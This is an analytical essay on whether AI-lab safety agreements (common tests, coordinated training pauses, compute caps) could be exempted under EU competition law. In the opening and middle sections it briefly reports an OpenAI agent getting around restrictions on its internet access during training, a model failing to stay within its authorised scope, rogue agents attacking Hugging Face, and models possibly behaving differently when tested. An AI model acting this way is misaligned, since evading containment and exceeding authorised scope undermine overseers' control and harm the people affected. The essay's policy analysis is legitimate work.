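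In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

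These decisions weaken the claim that no lab will ever slow down alone. OpenAI also did what a company should do under the guidelines, which is to deal with its own dangerous product. But it acted after its models had caused trouble, when carrying on would have exposed it to lawsuits and action by regulators. Agreement C would also stop labs whose models had passed every test, and OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence on whether those labs would stop voluntarily. The pauses also don't show how much a lab would lose by waiting six months, because the August pause lasted only two weeks.

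Anthropic's six-week delay in November is better evidence of voluntary restraint, especially as its policy no longer promised a pause. These events suggest that competition discourages labs from promising to pause more than it discourages them from pausing. The labs' best argument is therefore that an agreement would make restraint reliable, since they could not claim that it would create restraint where there had been none.

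An authority should also check how independent the later decisions were. OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks by mid-September. The pauses are weaker evidence of what each lab would do alone if those talks influenced them.

### What the AI Act already requires

According to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, the systemic risks that providers must assess and reduce under the AI Act include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation and AI that operates outside meaningful human control. The Act also requires providers to protect these models against theft and other security breaches.

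A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how providers can comply. A company that signs the safety chapter must set its own acceptable level of risk in advance, and may continue to develop, release or use a model only if the risk stays below that level. In many cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

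Most of the frontier labs have therefore already promised to stop when a model becomes too dangerous. A pause that the Code would require anyway doesn't count as a benefit of Agreement C. But each signatory sets its own limit, and the Code doesn't require one lab to stop because another lab's model failed a test. A common and stricter limit would go beyond the Code, which leaves some room for an agreement.

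The labs might have more room to argue that they must act jointly if Huijts is right that the Act generally leaves out internal research models and testing before release. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that other lawyers also think the Act does not cover testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open.

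The Commission seems to take a broader view. Its AI Office has asked providers whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of, a question that makes most sense for models under test. The Act also requires providers to address risks that arise from developing a model, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's life begins when its main training run starts. Most plausibly, the duties can apply during training if the lab later sells the model in the EU, but not to a research model that it never sells. This gap matters because most of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model.

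Enforcement has only just begun. The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand documents and interview employees, and has added 38 staff. Euronews reported that by mid-October the Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, though Constantin had not independently verified the report. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* mentions fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, but the Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

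The labs can argue that they need an agreement because the Act does not cover internal models, which is consistent with what they would probably tell the AI Office in their own defence. They should not argue that they need one because the Act is poorly enforced, since the Commission would reply that each lab must obey the law anyway.

### Less restrictive alternatives

Unilateral commitments are the first alternative an authority would consider. A lab could publicly promise to stop training at a certain level of capability if independent evaluators confirm that its rivals have stopped too. This could be enough if the labs' only fear is being left behind, as in the 60% case. But a lab can withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did. Matching promises by several labs also carry some legal risk, because they might look like a concerted practice.

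Evaluators make labs' promises easier to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have each agreed to admit them, and neither needs the other's permission to do so. Evaluators' reports could also lead customers to demand safer models. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition fixes some problems, because customers complain about unreliable models and a lab that finds a solution puts pressure on the others. Customers put much less pressure on labs over dangers they rarely notice, and although evaluators can report those dangers, they can't make a lab stop.

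A common safeguard standard is the alternative most likely to defeat Agreement C. The labs would agree on what protection a model with a particular dangerous capability needs, and each would continue once its own model had that protection. A lab that solved the problem in three weeks would wait three weeks, so the labs would still compete, and on safety. To justify a fixed pause instead, the labs would have to show that the standard would work significantly less well. They might be able to show this if no one yet knew what protection was sufficient. Such uncertainty is more plausible for loss of control than for cyber misuse, where a lab can at least restrict who has access to the model.

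Legislation would bind every lab, but the labs cannot pass it themselves, and the 2004 guidelines do not require them to consider hypothetical alternatives. The possibility of a future law therefore shouldn't make their agreement fail the indispensability test, though it is a good reason to have the agreement end when a law replaces it.

Stricter liability is another option. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm's share of the damage should equal its share of the technology's total value. A lab that receives a third of that value should therefore pay almost €5 trillion for the €14.85 trillion catastrophe in the earlier calculation, which no lab could do. Liability could deter smaller accidents, but it is not a realistic substitute for preventing a catastrophe of that size.

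### Agreement B: common tests

Agreement B should pass the first step if the labs can show that common tests provide something their separate tests do not, such as comparable results. The European Commission accepts that cooperation may be necessary to cover the fixed costs of setting up and monitoring a standard. It also considers a common minimum generally sufficient, because companies remain free to do more.

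The labs would also have to explain why B is binding. One reason is that a lab in a hurry might skip voluntary tests, which is a fairly simple form of the first-mover problem. This reason is convincing if the tests take weeks, but not if they take an afternoon.

If the labs extended B to models they use internally, they would fill the possible gap in the AI Act and strengthen their claim that the agreement is necessary. B should leave out tests that the Act already requires and exempt minor updates to models that have already been tested. It should also have a review date, because tests become outdated and official standards may replace them. The evaluators only need to tell the other labs whether a competitor has completed the tests.

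### Agreement C: a six-month pause

**Agreement C** might pass the first step. The labs can argue that one lab's pause achieves little if the others continue, and that unilateral promises have proved unreliable. But several of its clauses, as drafted, would probably fail the second step.

The trigger is too broad because one lab's failed test stops every lab. The agreement could instead require each lab to run the same test on its own models and stop only if those models also fail. A lab whose models pass could continue and repeat the test at regular intervals, which would address the worry that other labs will develop the same capability a month later. Stopping every lab at once is defensible only if the danger could appear during training before a test detects it, or if the labs' models are so similar that one failure is strong evidence about all of them. Under either design, an independent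 evaluator should confirm the failure so that a faulty test doesn't halt the industry.

C's scope is also difficult to defend. It stops all training of new frontier models, whereas OpenAI's August pause covered only one kind of training and its September pause covered work with tools. Whether or not OpenAI chose the right scope, its pauses show that a narrower pause is technically possible. If the danger came from training a model to use hacking tools, the labs would have to explain why they also needed to stop work on, for example, its ability to translate.

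The weakest clause is the six-month length of the pause. The exemption covers a restriction only while the labs need it, and six months is not tied to any particular safety work. OpenAI's first pause took two weeks. The labs could keep six months as an upper limit and let each lab resume earlier once an evaluator confirms that its safeguards work. They should not vote on when a competitor may resume, because a lab that was behind would have a reason to vote for more time.

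For the pause to work, each lab has to know that the others have stopped and which capability caused the alarm. Confirming that the others have stopped could require records of computing use, but an independent monitor could collect these and report only whether a lab was complying. The labs do not need to know whose model failed or how far along it was.

There is also a safety reason to limit this information. *Information Hazards in AI Races* models how competitors react when they learn about one another's capabilities. In the model, they compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety to win if they are close. A pause that revealed two labs to be level could therefore make the race more dangerous as soon as the pause ended.

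With these changes, C would become a conditional pause that covers only the dangerous kind of training and ends when the safeguards are ready. That version has a reasonable chance of meeting the third condition. A court might reach a similar result by striking out the clauses that fail, but only if it can separate them from the rest of the agreement. The clause that sets the length of a pause is hard to separate, because without it nobody would know when to resume.

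### Agreement D: a compute cap

Instead of the permanent cap in **Agreement D**, the labs could agree to limit dangerous capabilities, or let a lab exceed the cap once evaluators have approved its safeguards. Under either option, a lab that had a safe way to train larger models could use it.

Their best reply is that tests may fail to reveal what a model can do, whereas a lab can measure computing power before training begins. This advantage would count for more if evaluators found that models often behaved differently when they were being tested. It might justify a temporary cap that rises on fixed dates unless the evaluators object, but not a permanent one.

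D might not reduce the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the danger depends on how many firms there are. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety in a market with few firms, because each can put more resources into safety as well as capability. By the same logic, restricting resources in such a market could make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. D caps training runs rather than total resources, so a lab could use the spare computing power for safety research. But D doesn't require this, and the lab could instead run more copies of the models it already sells.

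## Pauses and compute caps: how much competition must remain

Even a pause that the labs needed and kept as short as possible would be unlawful if it left too little competition. Under the fourth condition of Article 101(3), an agreement must not give the parties "the possibility of eliminating competition" for a substantial part of the products concerned. The condition is absolute, so an agreement that fails it could not be exempted even if it prevented a €14.85 trillion catastrophe.

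The Commission's 2004 guidelines put rivalry ahead of efficiency gains because companies without rivals innovate less and charge more, so customers eventually lose more than they gained. That is a good reason to distrust short-term cost savings. It is less convincing against an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe, because restoring competition later can't undo deaths. But the Treaty requires some competition to remain, however large the benefits.

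The labs could reply that a pause protects competition, because a catastrophe would destroy it along with everything else. A court would probably reject this argument because it relies on the size of the pause's benefit. The condition concerns what the agreement allows the parties to do, however large the benefit.

### What authorities examine

Because the condition refers to the "possibility" of eliminating competition, an authority doesn't have to show that the labs have eliminated it or plan to. If Agreement C let the labs extend the six-month pause by majority vote, that clause could be a problem even if they never used it.

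No fixed market share rules out an exemption. The Commission considers how much competition existed before the agreement and how much the agreement removes, so a smaller reduction can rule out an exemption where competition was already weak. It also considers whether developers outside the agreement are able and willing to take customers from the parties. During a pause, an outside developer with 5% of the market and a nearly finished frontier model might protect customers much more than one with 20% that can't obtain more chips.

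Potential competition counts too, if entry is realistic. The Commission looks at the cost of entry, how much of it a failed entrant could recover, the scale an entrant needs and whether anyone has entered successfully recently. In *Superleague*, the Court of Justice treated a very large combined market share as one indicator among several. The Court also considered it relevant whether an agreement that closes off one form of competition leaves others open.

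How much competition remains depends largely on which products are "in question". If frontier models form their own market, the parties to C supply nearly all of it, but if customers regard somewhat weaker models as good substitutes, the market is larger and more competitors remain.

### Dominance and Article 102

Article 102 of the Treaty prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, which is roughly the power to act without much regard for competitors and customers. In *Atlantic Container Line* (2003), the Court of First Instance held that eliminating competition is a narrower concept than dominance. An agreement that creates or involves a dominant position can therefore still qualify for the exemption.

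But the exemption doesn't protect the labs from Article 102. On 3 September 2026, the Commission adopted guidelines on abuses that exclude competitors. Under them, a market share below 40% is a soft indication that a company is not dominant, according to Mondaq, and data and computing resources can be sources of market power. A frontier lab might therefore be dominant with a modest share. Several labs might also be dominant together, since the Court accepted in *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000) that companies linked by an agreement can hold a collective dominant position.

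This matters most for how the labs treat outsiders. If a cloud computing company joins a pause and refuses to rent chips to a start-up that won't join, that refusal could be an abuse even if the pause itself qualifies for the exemption. The company could cite a safety reason, but according to Mondaq, a dominant company must also show that its conduct does not eliminate effective competition.

### Whether one kind of rivalry is enough

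A pause restricts competition on capability but leaves labs free to compete on price. The Commission's guidelines contain support both for and against the view that this remaining competition is enough to satisfy Article 101(3).

In 2004 the Commission wrote that an agreement does not qualify for the exemption if it eliminates competition in one of its most important expressions, and gave price and innovation as the main examples. A sceptical authority would rely on this passage, because if the labs all stop developing better models, an important part of competition disappears however hard they compete on price.

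The 2023 guidelines are more permissive towards sustainability agreements. The Commission accepts that an agreement may cover an entire industry if the parties still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect. For example, they could stop competing on quality or variety if price was also important and each remained free to set its own. The washing machine exemption is consistent with this, because nearly the whole industry took part but still competed on price and other features.

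The two passages can be reconciled because both require the authority to identify what matters to customers in the particular industry. Energy use was one of many features of a washing machine, and the manufacturers could keep improving it above the agreed minimum. Capability is closer to being the whole product in frontier AI, at least for customers who use models to write software or do research. A cheaper model or a better app may matter more to someone who wants help with letters.

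The labs should therefore show that customers respond strongly to price and product design, and would keep doing so during a pause. They could compare how many customers switched after past price cuts with how many switched after a competitor released a more capable model. If nearly all switching followed new releases, the more generous passage would not help them much.

### Two exemptions for capacity cuts

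The Commission has twice exempted agreements in which most of an industry cut its capacity together. In *Synthetic Fibres* (1984), the producers needed several attempts to draft an agreement that left enough competition. The ten largest polyester producers asked for permission in 1972, but the Commission refused. In 1978 eleven producers signed a new agreement to cut surplus capacity. The Commission objected to its production and sales quotas, and the producers revised it, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of the UK Parliament.

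The Commission exempted the later agreement, under which ten producers would cut capacity by about 480,000 tonnes by mid-1986 (Hansard, *Synthetic Fibres Agreement*, 1983). It considered that the agreement left enough competition. Each producer still decided how much to make in its remaining plants and what to charge, companies outside the agreement competed with the ten, and the coordination was temporary.

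In *Stichting Baksteen* (1994), Dutch brickmakers agreed to close surplus brickworks over about five years. The Commission again relied on competition among the remaining plants and from producers outside the agreement. What happened afterwards is disputed. Konrad, a member of the European Parliament, alleged in a written question to the Commission (*Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry*, 2002) that prices had risen dramatically, a few companies now dominated the market and outsiders faced boycotts. Konrad also claimed that the exemption covered only common bricks although the Dutch industry mostly made facing bricks.

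These are allegations in a parliamentary question, and brick prices can rise for many reasons. But they describe the danger of a temporary pause. The closures end on schedule, but by then the market may have fewer independent companies.

Both decisions would be harder to obtain today. In 1994 the European Commission still distinguished agreements of this kind from ordinary cartels. The contents page of its *XXIVth Report on Competition Policy* (1995) has separate headings for the "unexemptability of hard-core cartels" and *Stichting Baksteen*. By 2008, after the Irish beef judgment, the Commission was calling capacity agreements hardcore restrictions.

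Van de Walle de Ghelcke (2012), in *Crisis Cartels*, asked whether the two decisions were outdated, because they date from when companies notified their agreements in advance. He quoted a submission to an OECD debate in which the EU predicted that companies would find it "very difficult" to defend such an agreement under Article 101(3). The Irish beef processors abandoned their attempt before a court could test that prediction.

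However, the fourth condition would probably not be the main obstacle today. Some competition remains when producers cut surplus capacity but still set their own prices and face strong outside competitors. They would have more trouble showing that customers were fully compensated and that the agreement was indispensable, because unprofitable plants tend to close without one.

Labs could cite both decisions to show that a restriction covering most of an industry can leave enough competition. The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because the fibre and brick producers were cutting structural overcapacity by closing plants that customers no longer needed, whereas a pause would stop work on the labs' next and most competitive products. Van de Walle de Ghelcke quotes the Commission's definition of structural overcapacity, which requires a prolonged fall in the use of plants, substantial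 losses and no prospect of lasting improvement.

### The frontier market in 2026

The AI industry looks competitive by some measures. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%.

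The OECD also tracks which developers offer the best performance available at a given price. Their number rose from two to eight over three years, and a developer usually stays in this group for only a few months. The group includes large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China.

The figure of eight probably overstates the competition that a pause would leave. A company can be counted among the eight by offering a mediocre model very cheaply, so some of them may be unable to train a model as capable as the best. The OECD itself describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" because entry is expensive. Data on market shares are also scarce, which makes it harder for labs to meet their burden of proving that enough competition remains.

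The Commission has set no minimum number of labs that must remain outside a pause, but its 2014 guidelines on technology licences offer a rough comparison. There it considered an infringement unlikely if customers could choose among at least four independent technologies besides those of the parties, at a comparable cost. If six of the eight labs joined a pause, the two left outside would fall short of that, though the six could still show that those two were unusually strong competitors.

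The most important outsiders are likely to be Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. A paused lab can't easily stop its customers from switching to such a model, and dozens of companies can sell access to it. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. That gap changes quickly, so the labs would need a current estimate when they signed the agreement.

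Some European customers can't use these models freely. A bank may reject a Chinese lab's online service for security reasons but accept the same lab's open weights on its own servers. A government department might refuse both. An authority should therefore count labs outside the agreement as competitors only to the extent that the participating labs' customers would switch to them.

During a pause, competition is more likely to come from developers that already have a large model than from new entrants. The OECD reports that three cloud providers had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90% of the market for the processors used in AI. A start-up needs cloud services and processors, along with scarce staff and a great deal of money, and six months is very little time to get them.

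### Agreement C: a temporary pause

Agreement C is more likely to meet the fourth condition because the labs still compete on price and existing models, and because the pause ends after six months.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines support the second point. Under them, eliminating competition for a limited period is no obstacle if it does not affect competition afterwards. In the Commission's example, competitors temporarily limit production of a product with a harmful ingredient to introduce a greener substitute. C would resemble this example more closely if it included the duty to develop safeguards, which would also help it under the first condition.

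However, market leaders in this industry often lose their position within a few months, so the six-month pause could deprive customers of the benefits of a change in leadership.

The pause could also change the market permanently. A large lab can live on its existing revenue, but a smaller one may need an impressive new model to persuade investors to keep funding it. If the smaller lab goes bankrupt during the pause, competition does not fully return afterward. Customers might also sign long contracts with the leading lab because they know nothing better will appear for half a year.

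How much competition remains during a pause depends largely on which labs have to stop. If every lab stops, none can catch up with those ahead of it until training resumes. If the pause covers only labs whose models have the dangerous capability, the labs behind them can narrow the gap. The conditional pause discussed under indispensability, in which each lab tests its own models, is therefore better for competition too.

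C also has a drafting flaw that could make the pause permanent. A failed test triggers a six-month pause in training, but the model that failed still exists when the pause ends. If the labs test it again and find the same capability, the wording could require another pause. The labs should allow only one pause for each capability and cap the total months of pause in any two-year period.

With those changes, C has a reasonable chance of meeting the fourth condition if at least some strong developers remain outside. If every serious developer joins, the labs would have to argue that they still compete on price and products and that the pause is temporary. The 2023 guidelines make that argument possible, but a court could decide that a six-month halt to the main form of competition is too much.

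### Agreement D: a standing compute cap

**Agreement D** restricts competition less than C in one respect, because the labs can still compete to train better models. The labs could compare the cap to another of the Commission's 2023 examples, in which all manufacturers in an industry agree not to use one polluting technology but continue to compete on price or quality.

That comparison works only if the labs have other good ways to improve their models. A manufacturer that gives up one production process can switch to another and offer much the same product. If the most capable models require more computing power than the cap allows, labs under D can't offer them.

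D could open the market to newcomers, because a cap limits how far the leaders can pull ahead by spending more and so gives smaller developers a fixed target. Suppose a training run at the cap costs €500 million today and the cost of computing falls by a quarter each year. After three years the same run would cost about €211 million, and more companies could afford it.

But if newcomers had to join D, it would shut out any whose main advantage was access to huge computing power. The established labs would also keep their first-mover advantages, such as user data, which the OECD regards as a risk to competition. If nobody can overcome these advantages with a larger training run, the labs' ranking may become more stable.

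A cap set below the largest existing model could preserve the labs' current ranking. A lab that had already trained a model with three times the permitted computing power could keep selling it while the agreement barred rivals from matching it. To prevent this, the labs would have to set the cap above every existing model or withdraw the larger ones, and withdrawal would deprive customers of products they already use.

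A standing cap also can't rely on the Commission's tolerance for temporary restrictions. Its effect on competition probably grows as better hardware widens the gap between what labs could build and what the cap allows. D would most likely fail the fourth condition if it bound nearly all the frontier labs while larger training runs remained the main route to better models. It would have a better chance if the cap rose on fixed dates and several strong developers stayed outside the agreement.

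### The coverage dilemma

Developers outside the agreement can continue to compete during a pause, but they can also build the dangerous models that the pause is meant to delay. Stronger outside developers therefore make it easier for the participating labs to meet the fourth condition but harder for them to prove a benefit under the first.

The table gives the results of a simple calculation in which most labs pause for six months while outsiders continue at their previous speed. It shows how long the pause delays the next dangerous capability, and for how much of the pause an outsider offers a model at least as good as the paused labs' models.

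| How far outsiders are behind | Delay in the next dangerous capability | Part of the pause in which outsiders match the paused labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 5 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | None |
| 12 months | 6 months | None |

On these assumptions, a pause creates delay only until an outsider catches up with the paused labs. If outsiders are three months behind, a six-month pause provides only three months of safety. The outsiders might speed up because customers and researchers move to them, or slow down because they had been learning from the leading labs' models.

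The same evidence could therefore weaken the labs' case. To meet the fourth condition, they might submit a study showing that customers can switch to an open-weight model of nearly the same quality. An authority could then ask how the pause lowers the risk if a nearly identical model remains available to everyone, including attackers.

The dilemma is less severe when each lab adds its own risk. Suppose eight labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident during training in the next six months. The chance of at least one accident is about 15%. If six labs pause and two continue, it falls to about 4%. The July attack on Hugging Face was closer to this kind of danger, because it resulted from one lab's failure to contain its own models.

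A partial pause does much less to prevent harm from a capability that becomes dangerous as soon as anyone develops it. If each of the eight labs has a 50% chance of developing it within six months, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. If six of them pause, the chance is still 75%. To prevent this harm, an agreement has to cover almost every lab, so its members can no longer cite outside labs as evidence that competition remains.

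The labs should therefore specify which danger the pause addresses. If it is accidents during training, they could defend a pause that covers only part of the industry. If it is a capability that any one lab could release into the world, the pause would have to cover nearly every lab, and the labs would have to argue that the remaining competition on price and products was enough to satisfy Article 101(3).

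### European objections to pacing

Il Foglio calls Amodei's proposal a sort of cartel among today's largest companies, which are American. It sees the proposal as a familiar strategy of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic voluntarily lets in independent evaluators, then asks governments to require them of everyone else, which could hurt smaller competitors more than Anthropic. The article argues that Anthropic is both the bootlegger and the Baptist in economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", where bootleggers supported bans on selling alcohol for profit and Baptists supported them out of conviction.

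The objection has some force even if Amodei is sincere. A fixed testing cost of €10 million is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but serious for one with €50 million. But Il Foglio is criticising a legal duty to admit evaluators, which does not by itself stop anyone from training models. A voluntary pause that binds only its signatories would raise their costs and could help outsiders win customers.

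European developers such as Mistral, a French company that releases many of its models with open weights, would have different reasons to object depending on whether they joined. If Mistral joined and had to stop training while it was behind the American labs, the pause would protect their lead. If it stayed outside, it might gain customers, unless the signatories used their influence over chips, cloud services or safety standards against it. During the negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. His argument would also count against a limit on training that companies agreed among themselves.

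An agreement could also conflict unnecessarily with Article 101(3) if its scope is too broad. Black Forest Labs, a German company, develops models that generate images. A pause triggered by a language model's hacking skills should not apply to it, because stopping its work would reduce competition without addressing the danger.

The labs might also coordinate more than they announce. Il Foglio mentions a report from September that leading labs were discussing an informal agreement to stagger the release of their models. The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared to be narrower, so it is unclear how far any such discussion went. Staggered releases would be difficult to defend because each lab would have a period without a new competing model, and the models would reach the market with no additional safeguards.

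### What the labs could offer in reply

Open membership is the most obvious answer to the charge that the agreement is a club for the largest companies. It lets smaller developers see the test results and help write the rules. But every developer that joins a pause is one fewer source of competition during it. The labs should therefore share the safety information with any developer, but require a pause only from labs whose models have reached a defined level of capability.

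This would let smaller companies catch up, but one of them might then develop the dangerous capability first, so the duty should begin as soon as a developer approaches the defined level. Evaluators could apply the same tests to every company, whether it was American, Chinese or European.

**Sunset clauses**, which end an agreement on a fixed date, would help the labs rely on the Commission's argument about temporary restrictions. The agreement should end automatically unless an independent body finds that the danger remains. If the labs could renew it themselves, an authority might treat a series of six-month pauses as one long restriction. For D, each renewal should also require new evidence that the cap still lowers the risk and that competition under it remains strong.

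**Outside control of the trigger** matters because of the word "possibility" in the fourth condition. If the labs decide together when to stop and resume, they can suspend competition whenever it suits them. An independent evaluator that applies a test fixed in advance takes away most of that power, provided it has secure funding and a mandate that the labs can't change after an unwelcome decision. Outside control does not restore the competition lost during the pause, however, so an agreement that leaves too little competition would still fail the condition.

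The labs could also commit to supplying outsiders. The European Commission imposed such a condition in 1994, when British Rail, the French railway SNCF and a third company set up a joint freight service through the Channel Tunnel. It exempted the venture for five years and required the two railways to offer competitors the same rail services on equal terms. A lab that sells cloud computing could promise to keep renting chips to developers outside the pause without charging them more or making them wait longer.

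That promise would make the pause easier to defend under the fourth condition, but it might make the pause less effective, because the labs would be renting outsiders the chips to train models that the labs had agreed not to train themselves. The labs could reduce this problem by requiring every customer with a large enough training run to meet the same security standards, whether or not it had joined the agreement. A competition authority would then have to check that the standards addressed a real danger and were not a way to exclude outsiders.

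## What has been written on AI cooperation under EU competition law

In 2021, long before any frontier lab proposed a common pace, Hua and Belfield described the coverage dilemma as a "catch-22", because an agreement that leaves more competition is more likely to be lawful but does less to slow a race. Hua was a competition lawyer and Belfield a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their article is probably still the most detailed analysis of AI safety agreements under Article 101. Later EU commentary is shorter and deals mainly with whether cooperation restricts competition, while American writers mostly argue about whether labs need an exemption.

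### The fourteen forms of cooperation

Hua and Belfield took their examples from proposals that AI researchers were already discussing, and suggested safeguards for each.

| Form of cooperation | Main concern | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause: a lab stops competing with the leader and helps it | The market loses a close competitor | Decide alone, or leave enough competition |
| Windfall Clause: labs give away part of any enormous profits | Labs may sell less to stay below the threshold | No side agreement; a levy that rises in steps |
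| Secure enclaves: common rules for protected hardware | The rules may exclude competitors | An open process |
| Mutual monitoring | Labs see each other's research plans | A third party does the monitoring |
| Red-teaming: labs attack each other's systems to find weaknesses | Attackers may reveal their own technology | A separate team handles the information |
| Incident sharing | Recent incidents may reveal current research | Publish reports, or combine and anonymise them |
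| Compute accounting | Computing power is a major cost | A third party combines the figures |
| Advance notice of releases ("heads-up") | Rivals may agree on a delay | An independent body reviews the release |
| Seconding staff to a rival | Staff learn and pass on secrets | Strict separation, or outside staff |
| Third-party audits | Auditors may pass on secrets or turn some labs away | Independent auditors, open to all labs |
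| Bounties for finding faults | A rival may reveal its own methods | Share only what the report needs |
| Common benchmarks | Competitors may lack access | Fair and equal terms |
| Standard audit trails | The standard may favour one supplier's software | Accept equivalent software |
| Publication and release norms | Labs may jointly withhold products | Voluntary guidance |

They were most worried about the Assist Clause, advance notice and binding release norms, and thought the Windfall Clause and bounties carried little risk. Incident sharing is close to Agreement A, and common benchmarks are close to Agreement B. The list doesn't include a coordinated pause or a compute cap, since compute accounting would only record how much computing power a project used.

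They most often suggest an independent third party as a safeguard, but it must do more than pass information between labs. They cite *AC-Treuhand* (2008), in which the EU's lower court upheld a finding against a Swiss consultancy that had helped run a chemicals cartel without selling any chemicals. An evaluator that told one lab about another's release plans could therefore be liable along with the labs.

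They doubted that an engineer seconded to a rival lab could avoid learning commercial secrets, however strict the contract. They suggested that a body such as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the largest technology companies, could send its own staff into the labs and report on how far each lab could be trusted. Five years later, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would do much the same job.

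### The Assist Clause

The Assist Clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter is a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

A promise that OpenAI makes alone falls outside Article 101. But if rivals answered with their own promises, the Commission could treat the exchange of announcements as a way of reaching an understanding. It raised this concern in 2016 about container shipping lines that published their planned price increases. Hua and Belfield therefore advised labs not to persuade competitors to adopt the clause. By that standard, Amodei took a risk with his September essay, which two rival chief executives endorsed in posts. The risk is probably small, because the posts gave no dates or limits from which a competitor could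 tell what to expect. A lab that announced the length of its next pause and invited others to match it would run a much greater risk.

If the labs agreed on the clause and later acted on it, an authority could treat the agreement and the later conduct as a single infringement. Each participant could be liable for what the others did, and the five-year limitation period for fines would start only when the infringement ended. Hua and Belfield suggested letting each company carry out the plan in its own way. That wouldn't suit Agreement C, because a pause needs common rules for when to stop and how to check compliance.

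They also compared ways for a lab to slow down. A lab that moves its researchers to safety work can point to a benefit that may offset the lost competition, while one that dismisses them slows down just as much but has much less benefit to point to.

A lab could also join the leader's project, and their agreement might then fall under a block exemption, a regulation that exempts a whole category of agreements in advance. The block exemption for joint research covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, a limit the Commission kept when it replaced the regulation in 2023. Hua and Belfield thought an AGI leader and its helper would probably exceed it. The labs in Agreement C would not qualify whatever their market share, because labs that merely stop training are not doing research together. The exemption can therefore cover two small labs that merge their AGI projects but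 not two that agree to wait, which is a drawback if the aim is to slow development.

### How they applied the four conditions to the clause

The **efficiency gain** would be a more thoroughly tested AI system. Competition law usually assumes that racing produces better products, so the labs would have to prove that it makes AI less safe. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer still held the usual view in September 2026. The labs could now cite economic models in which competition leads to early release, such as the one by Choi and colleagues. But Hua and Belfield quote the Commission's 2007 *MasterCard* decision, which dismissed general references to economic theory without supporting data, so the labs would have to show that their own market resembles the model.

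They suggested relying on cost savings as an alternative, because these are easier to prove than safety gains. Cost savings help meet the first condition but may not satisfy the second. If shared testing saved €100 million and customers received all of it, they would recover only 1% of the €10 billion that the pause in the earlier example costs them.

**Indispensability.** They asked whether more monitoring or auditing would achieve the same safety with less harm to competition. This alternative was fairly speculative in 2021, but the labs have since promised to admit evaluators, which makes it realistic.

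The fair-share condition requires a net benefit to users of the eventual technology, and the remaining-competition condition requires that enough other companies still be trying to develop it. To escape the catch-22, the paper proposes slowing the race considerably while leaving some viable competitors outside the agreement. It predicts that this would happen anyway, because some companies would refuse to join.

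Hua and Belfield also advised labs to cooperate as early as possible, since stopping reduces competition less when a company is years from a finished product. The advice is sound on competition grounds, but early on the labs have the least evidence of danger. Agreement C requires a test to reveal a dangerous capability, and by then the labs are likely to be close rivals with products nearly ready. Hua and Belfield considered this situation the hardest to defend.

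### Monitoring, advance notice and release norms

Hua and Belfield readily accepted the safety benefit of mutual monitoring. They cited *Asahi/Saint-Gobain* (1994), in which the Commission exempted a joint venture to develop a new type of car glass partly because it would make driving safer. They found indispensability harder to show, because a research institute could usually do the monitoring instead. Labs could justify monitoring each other only if nobody else had the technical skill.

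Giving rivals advance notice of a model is riskier. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that before it announced GPT-2, an early language model, it had not known whether or when other labs would publish similar systems, and it recommended better communication between labs. Competition authorities see that uncertainty as part of what keeps companies competing. If a lab shows its rivals an unreleased model and they persuade it to wait, the result may be an agreement to delay output, which an authority could treat as a restriction by object. Hua and Belfield thought better security might count as a benefit but advised against claiming "interpersonal trust", which they considered too speculative.

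They had few concerns about publication norms that only advise researchers. Norms that forbid a release raise more concern, partly because a few large companies could write them to hold back a rival. Instead of withholding a release entirely, a lab might publish a redacted version or give access to a trusted group. If Agreement B added a pass mark, the labs would likewise need to explain why a model that failed had to stay off the market entirely.

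### What the 2021 analysis could not foresee

Hua and Belfield wrote while the Commission was still consulting on new guidelines. Working from the 2004 and 2011 versions, they warned that a narrow reading of the exemption would admit only improvements in economic efficiency. The 2023 guidelines allow a wider range of benefits and recognise collective benefits, so Hua and Belfield's doubts about whether safety counts are now partly out of date, but their doubts about proof still apply.

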